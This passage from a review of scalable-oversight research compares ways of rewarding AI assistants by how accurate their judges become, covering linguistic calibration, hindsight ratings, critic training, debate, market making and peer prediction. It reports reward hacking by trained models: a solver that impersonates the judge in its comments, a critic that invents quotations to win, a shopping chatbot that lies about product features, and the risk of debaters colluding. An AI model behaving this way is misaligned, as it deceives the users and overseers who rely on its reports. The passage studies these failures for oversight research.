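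Which assistant does better depends on whether the Bitcoin question is included. The hash rate measures the network's computing power, and many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher in the biased assistant's group, which put it closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduces errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. The researchers dropped the question after seeing the results, so this second ranking is tentative as well.

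A positive accuracy-gain score for the biased assistant isn't necessarily a mistake, because the assistant did help people if they ended up closer to the truth. But the score doesn't show that the advice was sound, and averaging hides the exchange-rate question, on which people with the biased assistant did worse than the control group. The bigger problem is that six questions are too few to rank two assistants. More participants would have measured the errors on these six questions more precisely, but wouldn't have shown which assistant would do better on a seventh.

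Developers can reduce the influence of a single question by asking for probabilities of yes-or-no events, such as whether the hash rate will exceed a given level. Under the Brier score, each such question can change the total by at most one point, whereas the logarithmic score has no such limit.

### The price of the signal

Human judgments are expensive when the effect is small. Suppose that unaided judges are right 70% of the time and developers want to detect a rise to 73%. With separate groups, the standard formula for the number of judgments in each is

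n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Accuracy rises from 70% to | Judgments needed per group |
|---|---|
| 71% | about 32,600 |
| 73% | about 3,550 |
| 76% | about 860 |
| 85% | about 120 |

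Detecting the three-point rise therefore takes about 7,100 judgments in total. Assisted and unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' main comparison completed about 14 ratings an hour, so this would take roughly 500 hours. It would take nearly 1,100 hours at the nine minutes per program that Wen and colleagues' reviewers needed.

The formula also assumes the judgments are independent, which they usually aren't. If each rater gives 36 ratings, and any two ratings by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of 2.75.

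Recording each judge's answer before and after help, as the accuracy gain requires, takes a much smaller sample because each person serves as their own comparison. If help corrects 8% of answers and spoils 5%, again a net rise of three points, about 1,130 before-and-after pairs are enough. Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. However, some people would correct themselves on a second look even without help, so developers would still occasionally need a group that answers twice unaided to measure how much of the gain comes from the assistant.

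Training a model takes far more judgments than one such comparison. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a small academic experiment, used 30,000 training episodes, each with its own reward. That is more than four times the 7,100 judgments above, and people rating 14 episodes an hour would need about 2,100 hours. The runs took about three days on eight GPUs, so about 90 people would have to rate answers for eight hours a day to keep up. Measuring a gain would add a second judgment to every episode.

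Individual rewards don't have to be statistically significant, because training averages over many of them, but they would be very noisy. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a single right-or-wrong score has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, about 15 times the three-point improvement that training is supposed to detect.

Developers normally use a reward model so that people don't have to judge every output during training. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 examples and their general one on 38,716 comparisons. A reward model could learn to predict accuracy gains in the same way, but the assistant could then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers could instead replace the human judge during training with a language model that reads the assistant's message and outputs a belief, then test the finished assistant with people.

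## Experiments that train models on a reader's accuracy

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write paragraphs that a simulated reader uses to forecast the answer to a question. The model's reward is the logarithmic score of that forecast. This method is the closest anyone has come to rewarding an assistant for its judge's accuracy, and several later methods change one part of it.

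### Linguistic calibration

Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts. For example, 40% of the answers that readers consider 40% likely should be true. The definition concerns the reader's beliefs, so the model can express doubt in any form, such as a percentage, the phrase "fairly sure" or a list of alternatives.

One test question is what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A model trained only to be correct wrote a confident paragraph about the Maxim machine gun. The model trained on readers' forecasts wrote a paragraph that gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. Both models' top answers are wrong, but a reader who takes the second paragraph's percentages at face value scores ln 0.25 = −1.39, while a reader who trusts the first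 paragraph gives the silencer no chance. In training, Band and colleagues raised such zero probabilities to 0.0001, so the score could not fall below −9.21.

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Training then had two steps.

The first step taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to express doubt. The researchers sampled eight paragraphs per request and had Claude 2 merge them into one, with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island*, the merged one should give that answer about 75% confidence. The researchers then used 10,000 requests to train Llama to write such merged paragraphs directly.

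The second step was reinforcement learning on 40,000 other questions. To avoid calling Claude for every paragraph, the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the candidate answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each candidate a probability. This surrogate reader made about 768,000 forecasts over 1,500 training steps of 512 paragraphs each. The same number of human readings would have cost about $650,000 at the $0.85 the researchers paid for each.

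The surrogate assigns a probability to each candidate answer separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. A paragraph that sounded certain of three different answers could get the maximum score if any of them was right. To prevent this, the researchers subtract λ|1 − Z| from the reward, where Z is the sum of the probabilities. For Z above 1, multiplying every honest probability by Z adds ln Z to the score but brings a penalty of λ(Z − 1), which is always larger if λ is at least 1. The researchers prove that the whole reward is strictly proper for any λ above 1, and they use λ = 5.

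Unlike the accuracy gain, this reward doesn't subtract the score of an earlier belief. The instructions tell the reader to ignore its own knowledge, so it has no earlier belief worth measuring. Such a reader is much easier to help than a real judge, who has their own evidence and may count it twice or trust it too much.

### How well it worked

The table gives the reader's calibration error, with accuracy in brackets. To calculate the error, the researchers group forecasts by the reader's confidence in the top answer, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero is perfect. The comparison model, also based on Llama 2 7B, was trained with a reward for outputs that contain the right answer.

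| Test | Rewarded for correctness | After step one | After step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Claude as reader | 0.367 (63.3%) | 0.166 (61.0%) | 0.108 (64.7%) |
| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 (59.6%) | 0.163 (57.4%) | 0.116 (60.1%) |
| Jeopardy questions | 0.359 (64.1%) | 0.162 (62.5%) | 0.088 (65.7%) |
| Science exam questions | 0.439 (56.1%) | 0.313 (54.9%) | 0.213 (56.9%) |
| Biomedical questions | 0.620 (38.0%) | 0.389 (38.5%) | 0.342 (38.9%) |
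| Claims in biographies | 0.601 (39.9%) | 0.301 (44.5%) | 0.266 (46.8%) |

The comparison model did badly because it hardly ever expressed doubt. Its human readers were almost always fully confident, and they were wrong 40% of the time. If it had attached "60%" to every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero and its readers' average squared error would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.24. Band and colleagues' model did more than attach one number to every answer, since its readers' confidence varied widely and roughly matched their accuracy at each level. But the paper doesn't report readers' average proper scores, so we can't tell how much accuracy they gained overall.

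Comparing the two training steps is a better test of the reward. With Claude as the reader, the second step cut the calibration error by about a third and raised accuracy by almost four points. Human readers showed similar changes, but they were tested on only 1,008 questions, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after the second step overlap for both measures.

The human readers saw the true answer along with each paragraph, so they weren't really forecasting either. They reported how confident the paragraph made them in its top answer and whether that answer was right. The researchers asked them to interpret the text literally. The researchers chose 15 readers from 117 candidates through two rounds of tests, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. Dropping people for disagreeing with the simulated reader makes the simulation look more realistic than it is.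 Even so, the correlation between the human readers' confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for the final model, compared with 0.89 between human readers on a small sample.

The biographies are the hardest test of transfer because a request for one gives only a name. A trivia request almost gives away the question the reader will need to answer. One asks for a paragraph on the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board a ship. Claude split 500 biographies into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The second step improved both calibration and accuracy, although the model had never trained on biographies. Band and colleagues attribute the accuracy advantage over the comparison model to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

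### Later work on expressing confidence

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a decision instead of a forecast. A simulated listener accepts or rejects an answer, and training favours responses that lead it to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Training treats accepting a wrong answer as a worse mistake than rejecting a right one. In a test on 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones.

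The simulated listener's own knowledge influenced its judgments, so the researchers deleted the final answer from each response. This left the listener to judge mainly by tone and detail. The trained model learned to hedge or admit ignorance when it was probably wrong, and to sound authoritative and give details when it was right. That helps a reader who knows nothing about the subject. But the researchers check only the final answer for correctness, so a made-up detail that makes a right answer more convincing gets the same reward as a true one.

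Other methods do without the reader. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and states its own confidence, q. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) summarises the reward as 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a proper penalty for the error in q. With a squared penalty, an answer that is right with probability p earns, at honest confidence,

p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average, so the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly. The choice of penalty matters. With a logarithmic one, an honest 50% guess earns −0.19 on average, while an answer that the model knows to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The guarantee therefore covers only some proper rules. *LoVeC* (2025) extends the idea to long texts by comparing the confidence attached to each statement with the result of a fact check.

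These rewards use no simulated reader that the model could exploit, but they measure what the model reports rather than what a judge learns from it.

### Rating advice with hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the user's rating as the reward but changed when the user gives it. In their main task, a chatbot advises a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three products. After the conversation, the customer buys one or walks away. Ordinary RLHF would ask for a rating at that point. Hindsight training first simulates what happens next, so the customer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution before rating the advice.

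A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes during training. The researchers also calculated the customer's true utility, which was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. On a scale from −1 to 1, a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with hindsight instead produced a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18.

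They then tested two versions of a newer chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot left them much worse off. Hindsight training also helped on other tasks. It raised average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up information from 44% to 50%, compared with 43% after training on immediate ratings.

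This is still an approval reward, because it depends on how satisfied the user is. The user is better informed, but only about the outcomes they get to see. In the human study, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not discover that a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Some consequences also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 10% less than the one before, the estimated difference between two chatbots can be off by up to 3.1 points after ten steps of hindsight and by up to 0.05 after fifty.

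In the opening example, hindsight would let the reviewer see the program fail on a long input before rating it, but only if the simulator knew that the program fails. In the shop, the list of features determines the outcome. For a program or a research plan, a simulator that could reliably predict failure would already provide the correct answer needed to measure the accuracy gain, and one that couldn't might show the reviewer a success that never happens. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. They also found that utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself. Hiding the conversation removes one way of cheating, but the simulator's own mistakes still affect the ratings.

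### Critics trained on what their critiques achieve

An assistant can also help by criticising a draft, and developers can then measure whether the next draft is better. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for such a critic. The tasks were creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts and another criticised them, while a much larger model calculated the rewards:

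- **Critique quality** is a rating of the critique alone.
- **Outcome gain** depends on whether the revised draft is better than the original.
- **TAISCORE**, their own proposal, asks whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it and whether that aspect of the text improved.

They gave the same writer different feedback on the same drafts, which scored 72.33 on average on a writing benchmark.

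| Feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A TAISCORE critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Critique from a much larger, untrained critic | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on outcome gain | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on TAISCORE | 2.78 |

Almost half of the improvement with the outcome-gain critic would therefore have happened without any critique. This doesn't bias the training much, because training compares four critiques of the same draft by the same writer, and the benefit of a second attempt is roughly the same for all four. But a revision can turn out well by luck, and training then rewards its critique. TAISCORE probably helps by filtering out some of this noise, but it doesn't establish that a critique caused the improvement, since it is only a model's judgment after reading the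 texts. The control with mismatched critiques, which did worse than no critique, is better causal evidence.

Rating critiques on their own has the same weakness as an approval reward. In a separate comparison, the judge rated critiques from larger untrained critics more highly than those from smaller ones, but the resulting revisions improved only slightly more on average.

The ranking of the three rewards depends on automatic scores. Three students compared texts from two of the trained writers for 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with TAISCORE critiques on 35 prompts and the one trained with the larger critic's critiques on 7, with 7 ties. They did not compare the three rewards. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique out of four as the original judge for 89.5% of prompts, which shows that the rewards don't depend on one model's biases. But two models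 can have the same biases, and none of these rewards checks whether the revised text is true.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a small experiment that used true answers. A critic read another model's solutions and earned a reward for convincing a model judge of the correct verdict on each. The critic's reward rose slowly. The paper suggests that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its initial verdict, and leaves the cause to future work. A judge that rarely changes its verdict would be a serious problem for any accuracy reward, since good and bad help would earn almost the same reward.

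### A prediction measure that failed

A researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety tried to measure how useful a response was without using an answer key. The researcher collected outside information related to a question, such as web search results, and measured how much better another model predicted this information after reading the response. Vague or evasive responses should score poorly because they don't help the model predict this information.

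The measure didn't work. Different predictor models disagreed about which responses were useful, and the scores didn't correlate with the models' ratings from users' votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The second result alone doesn't prove the measure failed, because those votes measure approval. The disagreement between predictors matters more, since a response that contained useful information should have helped most of them.

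The researcher suspects that the predictors picked up spurious correlations between individual tokens. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and most tokens have little to do with the text's factual content. A response that happens to share names, spelling or phrasing with a search result can make that result much easier to predict without saying anything informative about it. Band and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their reader assigns a probability to each complete answer, and Claude treats different wordings of the same answer as equivalent when it evaluates the final model.

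### From simulated readers to human judges

A model trained on a simulated reader may learn to exploit that reader's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) describes this in communication games where the simulated listeners were overconfident. The models trained to communicate with them drifted into conventions that other listeners didn't understand. Training with a group of listeners prevented this, because the group was better calibrated than a single listener.

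Band and colleagues also took precautions against exploitation. They penalised the model for moving too far from its step-one version, and they used Claude instead of the surrogate to choose among the five best-scoring versions. Their results show no clear sign of exploitation, since accuracy was 3.5 to 4.6 points lower with human readers than with Claude for all three models in the table, including the one that was never trained on a reader's forecasts.

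However, their model had little room to exploit anyone, because it mostly stated its confidence in percentages. Words like "likely" leave more room. In the study of such phrases that Band and colleagues used for the biographies, people took "likely" to mean about 75%. If a surrogate took it to mean 90%, the model would learn to write "likely" when it was 90% sure. Human readers would infer 75% and score 0.07 worse on average than if they had seen the number. An assistant has many more opportunities to exploit such mismatches when its overseer has to follow an argument about a complex program.

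Help that suits one reader can also be less useful to another, even when no exploitation is involved. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three writers, then used each critic to train the same 8-billion-parameter writer. The critic trained for that writer raised its score by 3.63 points, while one trained for a smaller model from another family raised it by 2.29. Most of the benefit carried over, but people probably differ from language models more than these two models differ from each other.

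The choice of training questions may matter even more. Band and colleagues acknowledge that trivia is only a stand-in for the questions people face when they make decisions. Their model's calibration error was three times as high on biomedical questions as on trivia. Readers of its biomedical paragraphs were right only 39% of the time, yet their average confidence could have been as high as 73%. Biomedical questions with short factual answers are also much closer to trivia than to judging whether a research plan is promising. The Anthropic fellow compared different prompts and found no correlation between accuracy at forecasting events and accuracy at academic reviewing, but calls the study preliminary.

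Training on labelled questions can make the assistant's stated percentages trustworthy on similar questions, but on other questions, a reader who adopts those percentages and ignores their own knowledge will repeat the assistant's mistakes. Developers could test for this by leaving one kind of checkable question out of training. They could then ask people who have some evidence of their own to forecast the answers before and after reading the assistant's text, without showing them the correct answers.

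## Experiments with opposing assistants

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It rewards an assistant for persuading a judge while an opponent argues against it. Developers can use it without knowing the true answers because the reward depends on the judge's decision. It differs from an ordinary approval reward in that a false argument has to survive the best objection that an equally capable system can find.

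In the code-review example, the fluent walk-through left the reviewer 90% confident that a broken program worked. Suppose the assistant's reward is the reviewer's final confidence that the program works, and an opponent earns 1 minus that amount. Without the opponent, the assistant would earn 0.9. If the opponent names the long input on which the program fails and the reviewer's confidence drops to 10%, the assistant earns only 0.1. Training would then favour arguing for programs that work.

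But if the program had in fact worked and the opponent had invented a failure that cut the reviewer's confidence that it worked from 90% to 10%, the opponent would still have received a reward of 0.9. The Brier accuracy gain would have given the opponent −0.80, because that reward uses the true answer. Debate rewards truth only if judges who have heard both sides tend to favour right answers over wrong ones.

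### Training with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win made their judge more accurate. That experiment assigned each debater a side, so it couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose the right answer itself. Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

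The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. The judge then read the solution and the critique and gave eight separate verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared debate with a solver that faced the judge alone and with one whose reward came from the true answers. In debate and the judge-alone setup, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

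| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate's peak was 2.1 points higher than the peak without a critic, which is about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. That percentage would fall to 24% if debate's peak were just one point lower. The researchers trained only one model on the true answers, three without a critic and four with one. They put the probability that debate had a higher peak than training without a critic at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

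The fall in accuracy without a critic matters more than the difference between the peaks. The solver's reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked and began to decline. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

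Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training. They also can't rely on new problems to expose tricks that fool the judge. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when a model judged the answers than when they were checked against true answers, probably because a trick that works on one problem works on most others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

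The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver did best when it could reply to the critic, less well with a critic but no reply, and worst with no critic. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it raised accuracy almost to the level debate had reached with the normal one.

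When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training with the reward still brought its peak accuracy close to that of a solver given normal instructions. They call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than a habit learned in training.

### How the critic exploits the judge

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected one. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

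Much of the rest was empty emphasis. According to the DeepMind team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" in a solution. When the judge was weakened, the critic also made up quotations from the solution.

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but let the critic's hidden reasoning be any length. They expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also keep out a sound objection.

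The team argues that a dishonest critic does little harm if the solver still learns to be right, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable when the aim is to train a solver, but an overseer who reads the debate to reach a decision needs a critic whose objections are true. The team also warns that debate can fail if both sides stop trying to win, since misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

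### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. They did not train any models. A stronger model answered programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged each answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In debate, the stronger model also supplied a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

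The table gives the change in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with critic (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
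| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In these pairings, judges endorsed 7 to 10 points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is useful for training, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards a mistake. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

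Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. But developers could test both conditions on questions with known answers before relying on a critic. They may not need a long debate, because in the pairings where the critic helped, 94–99% of verdicts did not change in the rounds after its first statement.

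These critics were free to agree and weren't rewarded for winning, so the results don't show what happens when training rewards persuasion. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated such training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal proof problems, selecting solutions without a critic favoured ones that fooled the judge, and adding a critic reduced this effect. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference.

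In DeepMind's early experiments, by contrast, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave results no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 questions and its method can only choose among texts that a model already writes. Unlike training, that method cannot produce a new trick that works on every question.

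### People as judges

All the judges so far were language models, which may respond to debate differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single consultant argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

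The comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than it appears from these figures, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are too small for the nine-point difference in final accuracy to be statistically significant.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the second change could be due to chance. A model judge that becomes less accurate with debate would be a poor source of rewards, even if debate would have made human judges more accurate.

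Human judges can be exploited too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which one debater's case appealed to a cognitive bias, and about 62% of the human judges sided with that debater. Only 13 of 194 written explanations alluded to the bias, and 8 of those 13 judges still chose the biased side. Of the eight judges who looked for inconsistencies in the arguments, only two chose the biased side, but eight people are too few to show that this strategy works.

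### Comparing what truth and falsehood earn

Most of these studies measure how accurate the judge becomes. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, instead compare what an assistant earns by arguing for each answer. Their agent score difference is

ln p(true) − ln p(false).

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the assistant argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the assistant argues for that answer. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29, and the assistant does better by telling the truth.

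The researchers' case against judge accuracy starts with an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the assistant chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so a judge who trusted it blindly would be more than 90% accurate. But the assistant would earn as much by lying as by telling the truth, so the agent score difference would be zero. The judge's accuracy would depend entirely on the model already being honest, and the reward would give the model no incentive to stay honest. An accuracy-gain reward would provide that incentive even with this judge, because checking the judge's answer against the true one would expose a lie.

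Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also object to a common comparison between debate and a consultant assigned to a random side. The judge always hears the right answer defended in debate but only half the time in consultancy, so debate has an advantage from the start.

They tested several methods on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a squared-error version of the score to avoid infinite values. By their formula, this version equals 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so the last column is half the score, in percentage points.

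| What the judge hears | Agent score difference | Extra belief won by arguing for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.235 | 62 points |
| One argument from one assistant | 1.229 | 61 points |
| One assistant, whom the judge can question | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate modestly improved the judge's accuracy. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge's average belief in the right answer was about 85%, compared with 81% for the judge alone. The judge did much worse when questioning a single assistant than with no help. This may be partly because the researchers told these assistants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

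The OpenTrust argument is convincing for training, where the behaviour the reward encourages is what matters, but less so as a reason to stop measuring accuracy. Probabilities of 4% and 1% give the same logarithmic difference as 80% and 20%, yet a judge who gives the truth a 4% probability rejects it even when an assistant argues for it. An overseer who has to act on the verdict needs to know when this happens.

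The measure can also reward overconfidence. When identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge hears the same debate whichever side we score, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The squared-error version then becomes 4p(true) − 2, a form of the improper linear score. A judge who favours the right answer 80% of the time therefore raises the average score from 0.72 to 1.20 by claiming certainty instead of 80% confidence. It makes sense to also report a proper score of the judge's beliefs.

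Finally, the test uses models that lie because a prompt tells them to. A model that had learned to deceive during training might lie more effectively. The average can also hide a few questions on which lying is well rewarded, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases.

### Market making with one model in two roles

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of Hubinger's market making. One copy of a language model, the market maker, states a claim, its reasons and a probability. Another copy, the trader, writes one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible in either direction. The market maker reads this sentence and makes a new judgment. This repeats until the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another or the market maker has made ten judgments.

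The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final judgments for 16 models on five sets of questions. The table shows the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
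| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. It rose in 33 of the 35 combinations for Qwen models, but in only 25 of the 45 for the other two families. The average gain for Llama models on misconceptions depends heavily on one model that gained 17 points. Without that model, the average gain is 1.0 points.

The trader may not have caused the improvement. The market maker also got several chances to reconsider, which can help even without criticism, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Gho and colleagues did not test a model that reconsidered without a trader. That comparison is especially important here because the same model played both roles, so the trader had no knowledge that the market maker lacked. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a weak judge could learn from a stronger trader, which is the situation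 overseers face.

The stopping rule does not guarantee a settled answer either. Successive probabilities of 40%, 50% and 60% satisfy it, although the verdict has just changed from no to yes. A market maker that ignores every argument also satisfies it after three judgments, even if its answer is wrong.

Gho and colleagues did not reward any model in this experiment, and they prompted the trader not to make up information. They acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides. Training the trader to move the probability would give it a reason to bluff the way DeepMind's critic did.

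## Experiments on peer prediction among language models

Peer prediction requires less of the overseer than debate, which depends on a judge who can follow the arguments. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a language model called the expert only has to predict what one participant (the target) will write, first without seeing the answer of another participant (the source) and then after seeing it.

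Participants take turns in the two roles. Added up over all targets t and experts j, the score of source s is

Sₛ = Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ)].

With four participants and one expert, each question requires 16 such comparisons. Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with the same participants' answers, to show how they tend to respond. The researchers then measure the probability the expert gives to the target's exact text.

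In the paper's illustration, the expert gives one target's answer a log probability of −309.0 on its own and −325.4 after reading Eve's answer, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Over all targets, Eve scores −16.7, Grace 33.8 and Ruth 34.9. These totals include how well each answer predicts itself, which has nothing to do with the truth and accounts for 24.3 of Grace's points. A variant of the algorithm leaves out this self-prediction, and without it Ruth leads Grace by 19.0 to 9.5.

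The answers include the participants' reasoning, which makes up most of the text and therefore determines most of the score. A similar measure failed for the Anthropic fellow, probably because the predictor models picked up on shared wording. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether more accurate answers score higher on this measure.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They rewrote multiple-choice questions to ask for free-form answers and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

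### Repairing a deceptive model

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage using scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters.

Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, wrote the answers for the repair. The repair used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 120,000 pairs, each made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question. DPO makes a model more likely to write the higher-scoring answer in each pair and less likely to write the other, without a separate reward model.

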